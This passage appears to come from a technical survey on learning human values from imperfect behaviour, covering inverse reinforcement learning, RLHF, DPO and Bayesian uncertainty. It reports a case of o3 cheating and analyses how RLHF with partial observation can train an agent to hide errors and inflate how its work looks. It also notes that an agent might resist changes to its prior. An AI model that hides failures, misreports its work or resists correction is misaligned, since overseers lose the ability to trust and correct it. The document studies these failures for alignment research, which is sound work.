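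The method can also handle some systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A learner given this information can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. A learner that isn't told which test results the doctor ignores can still find c under an additional technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Halving the error could then take four times as many decisions.

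Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the learner assumes only that the doctor's average cost is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited data do not determine c. Knowing how the doctor falls short of the best rule is more useful than knowing only that the shortfall is small.

All of these results are theoretical, and they assume that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor judges them correctly from whatever information they use. Suppose the doctor's threshold is 20 per cent, but they overestimate every risk near this level by a factor of two. They will start treating at a true risk of 10 per cent, and the learner will infer that they consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

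### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also become rarer as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find that what an observer can infer during this process depends on how the person learns.

Suppose first that the observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting a reward of 1 for whatever the person did last and 0 for everything else. But it may learn only which option is best. Someone who watches a thriller every night has an average loss of zero whether they love thrillers and dislike everything else or like all genres equally.

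The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates of their own rewards that approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person chooses each option and takes logarithms of the counts to recover the differences in reward. Early choices distort the counts, but their influence fades.

For example, suppose a thriller is worth 1 more to someone than a documentary, and β = 1. For the first 20 evenings, before they know what they like, they choose each equally often. After that, they choose the thriller 73 per cent of the time. The difference in value estimated from the expected counts is about 0.78 after 100 evenings and 0.98 after 1,000.

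This method separates values from mistakes by assuming that mistakes fade with experience while values stay the same. It therefore treats any bias that persists as part of the person's values. It also requires a known value of β and works poorly for options the person rarely chooses.

### Using people's own judgements

People often say that they regret something, were tempted, or did not think. Stuart Armstrong proposes using such statements as normative assumptions and openly labeling them as such. In *Normative assumptions*, he begins with the rule that expressions of regret give true information about what a person values.

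In Armstrong's example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. A learner can conclude that they prefer the sword only with an added assumption, because the person chose only their words, not the gift, and may simply have enjoyed saying them.

A perverse explanation remains. The person may want the sword, want to lie about it and fail to lie. To test this, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift arrives. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say that they wanted it, the perverse explanation requires a decision rule that works properly for obtaining gifts and backwards for talking about them. The ordinary explanation is simpler. A preference for simplicity could not separate values from mistakes by itself, but it becomes useful once the learner has a normative assumption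 to start from.

No observation can show that the rule about regret is correct. Armstrong therefore treats it as part of the definition of the person's reward function, and asks whether people find the resulting definition good. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) takes the same view, and describes having preferences as an interpretation of an agent, not a fact about the world. A reader of the earlier post objected that this seems to presuppose moral anti-realism, and that the proposal could be explained equally well without that assumption.

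The rule also sometimes gives bad answers. A person who thanks a formal relative for a present may be hiding their disappointment, and someone who regrets every decision doesn't reveal which ones were wrong. A system that relied on the rule alone might try to minimise regret instead of helping the person get what they value. Armstrong suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, and assuming their answers are correct. In a second post under the same title, *Normative assumptions*, he asks why a learner should use only regret when people say so much else about their aims.

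### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models are trained on many such judgements, in novels, advice columns and arguments about who was at fault. A learner could use a language model to assign a prior probability to each explanation of someone's behaviour, then update those probabilities as it observes the person. This would replace the even priors that Evans and colleagues used, and would allow for biases that nobody had listed. o3 identified its cheating as contrary to the user's intention, which suggests that language models can make at least some judgements of this kind.

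The main objection is that predicting people's judgements doesn't establish which of them are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. A model that predicted human judgements perfectly would reproduce this variation. If it could predict what a dietitian and a pastry chef would each think of someone's second slice of cake, its designers would still have to decide whose opinion to use.

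The objection is strongest where people disagree. Nearly everyone thinks that a person who knocks over a jar while reaching for it wanted the jar, and Armstrong notes that almost nobody considers the influence of an arbitrary number on prices to be a human value. In such cases, a model that predicts the common judgement provides a usable assumption. When people disagree, the model can show how opinion is divided. A learner could then keep several explanations open instead of adopting the most popular one, since further observation of the person may never correct a wrong choice.

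### A test with assigned preferences

Researchers can give a language model a set of preferences and check whether a learner recovers them, which they cannot do with people. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this with the models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 23 descriptions of characters with definite priorities, such as one who cares only about the environment, and had the models play three games in these roles.

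In each game, the model and a scripted partner chose how much to contribute to a common fund or take from a shared resource. The learner described the model's preferences as

value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights satisfy m + |q| + e = 1, and a is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner. The learner fitted these weights together with five features of the decision rule: how reliably the model chose better actions, how much it discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, whether it tended to repeat itself and how often it chose at random. A low contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to plan ahead, and fitting the weights and the decision rule together allowed for both explanations. The priors favoured good planning, so this method too assumed that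 behaviour was fairly close to optimal.

The inferred weights followed the assigned ones closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Extreme preferences were the easiest to recover. When the assigned weight on the payoff gap was 1 or −1, the average estimates were 0.98 and −0.99. The learner had more trouble with intermediate preferences, giving almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48, for assigned weights of one third and one half on money. For characters who cared only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another.

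Such a gap could mean that the learner made an error or that the model did not follow its instructions. We know the assigned preferences but not what guided the model's choices. The simulated agents of Shah and colleagues provide a cleaner test in this respect, because their programs did use the rewards that the learner had to find.

Abels and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by predicting choices the learner had not seen. Fitting both the preferences and the decision rule gave better predictions than fixing the preferences at their assigned values and fitting only the decision rule. This suggests that the models did depart from their instructions, but it is not conclusive because changes in the fitted preferences can also make up for faults in the behavioural model. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the preferences and the decision rule together does not separate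 them uniquely.

They also tested the models without assigned characters. In 15 sets of standard choice tasks, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. This difference remained in the final round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor long-term planning cannot fully explain it. The tests concerned the models' own choices, not their judgements about people, but they are a reason to check whether a model's answers to simple questions about values still hold in more complicated situations.

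## Human comparisons in the training of language models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The behavioural model can be wrong here too. It is also difficult that many people contribute to a single set of scores and that no rater can check everything the language model did.

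### What the fitted scores leave open

The usual behavioural model for these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The formula gives a probability for each choice in the data, and training adjusts the network to maximize the product of these probabilities.

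Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the fit to human comparisons, so scores of 103 and 102 fit as well as 3 and 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the amount added to the scores can be different for every prompt. This is harmless when a system chooses among answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in RLHF, because adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the expected score of all policies equally. Comparing two language models by their scores is also safe if both answer the same prompts.

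Comparing scores across prompts is unreliable. Suppose two drafts of a poem score 3 and 2, and two answers to a medical question score 1 and −1. A developer who sends every answer below 2 to a human reviewer would send both medical answers and neither poem. But medical scores of 6 and 4 would fit the comparisons equally well, because the gap between them is the same, and the developer would then send nothing. The overall level of the scores for each prompt comes from the network's built-in tendencies, not from the raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores are meaningfully comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

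Even for a single prompt, comparisons don't always give finite estimates of the differences between answers' scores. If an answer wins every comparison, for example, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist exactly when there is a chain from every answer to every other in which each answer beat the next at least once. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of comparisons in CoVal, an OpenAI data set, meet this condition.

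### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. RLHF usually maximises the expected score minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gives answer y the probability π₀(y), the best policy is

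π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from another gives

r₁ − r₂ = λ · log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − λ · log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly. Suppose the original model produces each draft of the poem half the time, the scores differ by 1 and λ = 0.5. The trained model should produce the better draft exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88 per cent of the time.

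The unknown amount per prompt therefore does not arise in DPO, but the other limits remain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO, like the Bradley–Terry model, identifies differences in reward only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. DPO and RLHF can also produce different policies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that even after a model has reached the best policy for RLHF, widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer can further improve its DPO objective.

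### Hidden context and the Borda count

A model that gives each answer a single score can fit the comparisons exactly only if the log-odds add up. For example, if A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 per cent, A has to beat C in 88 per cent. When no scores satisfy all such conditions, the fit is only approximate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitted scores are those whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

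The conditions can easily fail when raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters belong to one group and 40 per cent to another, that each always picks the answer they value more, and that all pairs are equally common:

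| Answer | Value to the 60 per cent | Value to the 40 per cent | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60 per cent |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 per cent |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 per cent |

B beats A in 40 per cent of comparisons, but everyone prefers B to C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C, which rank B first and imply that it beats A in 58 per cent of comparisons.

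Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always rank answers by the share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. In the example, the majority prefers A to both B and C, and B to C. The average values give the same order, but the fitted scores give a different one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the equivalence holds for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. With sparse data, it is harder to determine which rule a real reward model follows.

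No other method could reliably recover the average from the same comparisons. If the larger group valued A at 1.5 instead of 10, every rater would make the same choices, but the average value of A would be 0.9 and B would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. However, the fitted scores do rank answers by average value when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

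Whether the average is the right target is a separate question. Taking an average of 6 assumes that one group's units are worth as much as the other's, which the axioms of utility theory do not establish. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues that favours the average, a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off learns to leave out a grant for low-income students, because most users would rather read something else. But they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

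The Borda count has two practical weaknesses, whichever target one prefers. First, raters can gain by lying. If the larger group in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons and A would come first. Second, the result depends on which answers developers choose to compare. Without C in the data, A would win. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the frequency of a third answer from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, and more data would not change this.

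DPO ranks answers as Borda voting does, but it lacks some of Borda's other properties. Holliday and colleagues treat DPO as a rule that turns votes into probabilities, and show that it violates two axioms about adding voters that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies. One of these axioms, positive involvement, requires that adding a rater who ranks an answer first never makes that answer less probable.

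### Helpfulness, harmlessness and a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public data set from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the comparisons gets no information about which instruction applied to each. The researchers gave several reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a model to produce harmful output, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

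| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7 per cent | 49.5 per cent |
| Trained on both | 25.1 per cent | 68.2 per cent |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1 per cent | 66.2 per cent |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4 per cent | 66.2 per cent |

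The last two rows show their remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the network predicts a probability distribution over scores for each answer. In this version, it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. This spread would remain even with unlimited comparisons, whereas disagreement between several reward models reflects limited data.

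The improvement came from judging each answer by the score at the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted distribution, so that an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other scores badly. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, as the fourth row shows. The method also detected the mixture without any information about it. In a second version, which predicts a mean and a spread, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in value for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. The test measured which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

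Comparisons do not fully determine the distributions either. If each answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, the second version predicts that a rater prefers answer 1 with probability

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every spread changes nothing, and nor does adding a constant to the means. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two rough labels per answer resolve this: whether it is above a low standard of quality, and whether it is above a high one. Put the standards at 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements place an answer above the low standard and 50 per cent place it above the high one, its mean must be 1 and its spread about 1.

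These labels also fix the absolute level of the scores, which would make them comparable across prompts. Existing data sets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. The reliability of the level therefore depends on the reliability of those models.

### Learning about individual raters

Knowing more about who made each choice can distinguish cases that look the same in anonymous comparisons. A Boltzmann-rational rater picks the worse option less often when the gap in value is larger, so repeated choices by the same rater, unlike a single choice, can reveal whether A is worth 10 to them or only 1.5.

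Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times comparisons must be repeated to rank language models by their average value to users. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average value between two models. The obvious method estimates each user's preference on each task and averages the results. The number of repeats it needs grows with 1/Δ², because estimates restricted to the possible range are biased. If a true difference is at the maximum of 1, errors can only push the estimate down, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias. Better methods correct the bias and need a number of repeats that grows only with log(1/Δ), which Aiyer and Shao prove is the best possible. With these methods, a gap ten times smaller requires a fixed number of extra repeats instead of a hundred times as many.

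Their result assumes that every user has the same known β and that repeated choices are independent. The second assumption is doubtful for someone who remembers their last answer. Repeated choices are also scarce. An early data set from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Rankings of three or more answers can also provide information that pairwise choices do not. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. Rankings of all three answers would distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

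A personalised reward model avoids averaging across users by fitting scores to one user, but it has little data to learn from. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore infer only how much a user cares about each of several known rewards, and calculate a posterior over these weights. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90 per cent of the time did so 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. The simulated users followed the method's own behavioural model and prior, so these figures do not show how well the method would work with real people.

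A personalised model can also predict a user's choices well just by learning what everybody likes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a control for this, in which a model fitted to a different, randomly chosen user predicts the same choices. Only the improvement over that model is evidence that the personalised model has learned something specific to the user.

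### Differences that raters overlook

Raters who want the same thing can produce the same pattern of votes as raters who disagree. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers what happens when some differences are harder to notice than others. The log-odds of a choice are then

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format.

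Suppose A is worth 2 to every rater, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters easily see why B is better than C and choose B 88 per cent of the time, but A's advantages are subtle, so they choose it over B or C only 60 per cent of the time. Most choices are correct for every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The votes closely resemble those in the 60–40 example, where B beat C every time and A won 60 per cent of the time against each. A developer who saw only the votes could not tell whether 40 per cent of raters disliked A or whether A was worth the most to all of them but they often missed its advantages.

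Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value, attention and defaults, because for any proposed values and levels of attention, some set of defaults explains the data perfectly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner problem arising in ordinary labelling work. For example, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. Human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena) also contain inconsistencies around cycles that exceed sampling noise, so no single set of scores can represent them exactly. This is evidence against the simple model, though differences between raters could also cause these inconsistencies.

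### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater may also have no way to notice a problem. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only this kind of partial record, forms a belief about what happened, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns how good each history looks to the rater and trains the agent to maximise that.

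In their main example, an agent has to install software and can suppress error messages. For illustration, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and not trying 0. When the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried.

| Policy | True expected return | Return as it looks to the rater |
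|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1 | 2.8 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors. But if the rater thought a hidden failure was more likely than not, the rater would prefer visible errors, and the agent would learn to show them.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent's policy with the best policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the agent more than under the best policy, which makes the agent look better. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the agent less than under the best policy, but the true return is lower. For example, suppose an agent's successful installations normally leave no trace in the log. If a suspicious rater takes a missing entry to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent may fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read.

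They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever each history produces a definite observation and the policies that are best for RLHF and truly best differ. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. This result also applies to DPO.

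A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can do better, because it can interpret each choice as a statement about expected returns. Let G′ be a change in the returns of histories that some reward function could produce. The learner can recover the true returns, up to a constant, if and only if

the rater's expected value of G′ is zero after every observation only when G′ = 0

The installation example fails this test because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks that one successful run in ten used suppression. Then valuing success at 6 in both cases gives the same average as valuing it at 5 without suppression and 15 with it. Under the second set of values, suppressing errors is the best policy, and no comparison of logs can rule those values out. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is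 best. The example with the detailed log passes the test, so the rater's choices determine the returns in that case.

In four cases simulated by Lang and colleagues, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the choices were compatible with more than one answer. They also prove that if the choices determine the returns, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. Finding out what raters believe is a harder problem. People do not have beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

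Sometimes the learner lacks information, for instance about a user's goals or mood. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the error in the learned reward when the learner has to estimate such hidden states with an imperfect model. One part of the bound shrinks as raters make more comparisons, but another depends on the model's accuracy and doesn't change with more comparisons.

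### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also reduce misspecification by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rewards and then compared short stretches of driving. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher sum of rewards. People may instead prefer the one with better decisions, meaning less deviation from optimal driving. A stretch in which the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the destination may have the higher sum of rewards but the worse decisions.

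The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in several ways, and measured how many choices the rule predicted:

| Intervention | Sum of rewards | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each stretch | 48.6 → 75.3 per cent | 55.9 → 75.8 per cent |
| Teaching people to apply the rule | 53.7 → 75.5 per cent | 68.8 → 75.4 per cent |
| Teaching the rule in one game and testing in another | 60.0 → 86.3 per cent | 72.9 → 72.6 per cent |
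| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 per cent | 69.9 → 68.7 per cent |

The first figure in each cell is for a control group. The first intervention had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The first intervention also requires knowing the true rewards, so only the other three are usable in practice. The reworded questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" instead of which one people preferred.

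Better agreement with the rule did not always produce better reward functions. The algorithm often learned to drive poorly from the comparisons made by people who had learned to add up rewards in the original game. The likely cause is that these comparisons left another constant unidentified. Adding 2 to the reward for every move does not affect a comparison between stretches of equal length, but it can make driving around forever better than arriving. Only comparisons in which one stretch ends early reveal the difference, and choosing stretches at random produced too few of them. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

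One objection is that such training changes the data instead of the model, so the algorithm's assumption is still wrong about people who have not had the training, including users who click a thumbs-up button. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves, and that even a perfect model of human choice might be too cumbersome to use. The distinction is clear in their experiments because they assigned the rewards and could check the results against them. When raters judge by their own values, no such check is available, and a good fit may show only that they have learned the rule.

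In their survey for the experiment with two games, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.6 among people who learned the rule based on the quality of decisions and 4.8 among those who learned the rule based on the sum of rewards. Yet only the people who learned the sum rule changed their choices significantly. The training therefore had the most effect on the people who agreed with it less, which gives some reason for concern.

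## How confident the learner should be

Most reward-learning methods return the single reward function that best fits the data. A learner that acts for someone also needs to estimate how likely that function is to be wrong, partly because a learner that is certain of a person's values has no reason to ask about them.

### Probabilities for reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which gives every candidate reward function a probability. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a place from which its next move is partly random. The agent stays there 40 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of two other places. It may value the first place, or it may go there for the chance of reaching one of the others.

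To compare such explanations, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, not experimenting to see what is available, and follows the same policy throughout. Each choice then depends only on the current state, so the probabilities multiply:

posterior probability of R ∝ prior probability of R × product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all observed actions under R

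They treat β as a fixed number.

The prior can include what the designers know about the task. If the person probably doesn't care about most states, a suitable prior favours rewards near zero. For a task with a goal, the prior can instead favour mostly low rewards and a few high ones. In an adventure game, a locked door hardly matters once the player has the treasure behind it, so the prior can link the rewards of similar states.

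A method may have a prior even if its description doesn't mention one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's heuristic from 2000 returns the most probable reward function under a prior that gives more weight to rewards near zero. They warn that the most probable function can be unrepresentative if the posterior has several peaks, and they prefer the posterior average.

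Calculating this average exactly is impractical, so their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and spends more time at the more probable ones. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. The simulated agents were trying to maximise their rewards, so these tests did not show what happens when the behavioural model is badly wrong.

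### Odds that no observation changes

The grocery-shopper and walker hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so a learner that starts with odds of 70 to 30 between them will still have those odds after a million hours of observation.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong illustrates the difference from physics with a theory called Angel General Relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. An engineer would build the same satellite using this theory or general relativity, but equally well-supported explanations of a person's behaviour can lead to very different actions.

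A reader of the post adds that a learner could infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, and that this inference would still fit everything people do.

Armstrong mentions one case in which a tie between physical theories that make the same predictions would matter. An agent that cared about angels would act differently depending on which theory it believed. It would have reason to prevent anyone from changing its prior, even though the change would not affect its predictions. A value learner's actions can likewise depend on a probability that its observations never change.

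Such a probability is also hard to check. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, we can count how often it rains on those days. In the home-and-shop example, nothing the person does can show whether 70 per cent was too high for the grocery shopper. The figure could still be reasonable if it came from other evidence, such as a survey of why people walk to shops. It is harder to imagine what evidence would give the odds between a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour and one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate splits.

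### How a wrong model produces certainty

A tie at least leaves the learner visibly uncertain. With a wrong behavioural model, it can become sure of something false.

Suppose a person prefers salad to cake, but gives in and eats cake at 700 of 1,000 lunches. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It therefore estimates how much more cake is worth from the log-odds of the choices:

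log(700/300) ≈ 0.85

The standard error, which measures the sampling uncertainty in this estimate, is

1 / √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.07

The estimate is about twelve standard errors from zero, in the wrong direction. The person prefers salad, but a learner with a broad prior would give that a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion. More data would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If the person chose cake at the same rate, the estimate would be about four standard errors from zero after 100 lunches and 39 after 10,000.

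The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under mild conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the real probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if all the candidates are wrong. This divergence does not measure how close a candidate is to the person's values. In the cake example, it is zero, because someone who really valued cake 0.85 more would also eat it at 70 per cent of lunches. The learner's predictions would therefore pass every test on further lunches of the same kind.

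Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a wrong model can easily misjudge people's values if it is trained only to predict their actions.

In their simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and does the work on the last possible day. The learner knows that the work has a utility of −1 for her and has to infer how much she values finishing. One version of the learner assumes that she plans optimally apart from random mistakes. An optimal planner who cared about the paper would start at once, so after six days of waiting this learner is very confident that she does not care. When she finally does the work, it attributes all her behavior to randomness, and its estimate returns almost to where it began. A second version allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that Alice does not care.

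The first learner discovered its error only because it kept watching. If it had acted on its belief after six days, for instance by cancelling the paper, it would never have seen her finish.

Other errors barely affect a learner's predictions. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A learner that understands the goal could be right every day, but a small error in its model of the plan could make it less accurate than the learner that misunderstands the goal.

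One objection is that people who work towards a goal behave differently from people who enjoy the work, so more detailed data would favour the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but point to a case where the same expectation failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet programs that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than programs that modelled the trees.

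### Broader priors and reported ranges

A broader prior helped in Alice's case because it included the kind of mistake she was making. The same can be done for the lunches by adding a pull towards cake that the person would rather not feel. Let d be how much more the person values cake than salad, and t the strength of the pull:

log-odds of choosing cake = d + t

The lunches show that d + t is about 0.85, but not how much of this is d. If the learner's prior for each is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the learner gives a probability of a little under 75 per cent that the person prefers cake. If the designers expect temptation and centre the prior for t on 1, the probability falls to about 46 per cent. More lunches would hardly change either figure. The broader prior removes the false certainty, but the designers' assumptions about temptation now determine which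 food the learner thinks the person prefers.

Designers can also reserve some probability for the hypothesis that none of their candidates is right. This hypothesis must make its own predictions, and its usefulness depends on them. Suppose the person makes 500 of the 1,000 choices at the counter and picks cake in 90 per cent of them. They make the other 500 a day ahead and pick cake in 50 per cent of them. A Boltzmann learner with a single value for cake predicts 70 per cent in both situations, which is clearly wrong.

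If "none of these" means the person chooses by tossing a coin, the learner will still strongly favour its own model, because 70 per cent is right on average. If it means each situation has its own unknown rate, "none of these" quickly becomes far more probable than the learner's model. Neither version would help with the original 1,000 lunches, where the wrong model fits perfectly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) mentions robots that use a related method to estimate how well any of their hypotheses explains a person's input, and flag what they cannot account for.

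The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting every answer compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. For example, if 80 out of 100 people answer a survey and 60 of them say yes, between 60 and 80 per cent of the whole group would say yes. A narrower range requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

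In the lunch example, designers who assume that the pull towards cake is between 0 and 2 can report that cake is worth anywhere from 1.15 less than salad to 0.85 more. If they assume that the pull is at most 0.5, cake is worth 0.35 to 0.85 more than salad, so the person prefers cake. Readers who doubt the stronger assumption can see that this conclusion depends on it, which a single probability would not show.

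However, the range may be too wide to be useful. Without any limit on t, every value of d fits the lunches. The range also doesn't show which of its values are more plausible, and it can exclude the true value if the assumptions are false.

### Questions that separate the candidates

A learner that can ask questions can sometimes break a tie. A useful question for distinguishing the grocery shopper from the walker is whether a walk home from the shop is better than a quiet hour at home. With β = 1, the shopper prefers the walk 27 per cent of the time and the walker 73 per cent. If the learner starts with odds of 70 to 30 in favour of the shopper, one answer favouring the walk changes them to about 46 to 54, and the opposite answer changes them to about 86 to 14.

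Many methods choose questions by their expected information gain, which is how much the answer reduces the learner's uncertainty on average. If all the candidates give each answer the same probability, the gain is zero. In this example the learner starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty and the question removes 0.14 bits on average, so the learner would have to ask it several times.

This works badly if the learner is already confident about the wrong thing. In an example from Merker and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but giving little attention to how close it gets to people. An ordinary learner treats both distances as equally good evidence of what the person wants, and then has to use its first questions to correct the resulting errors.

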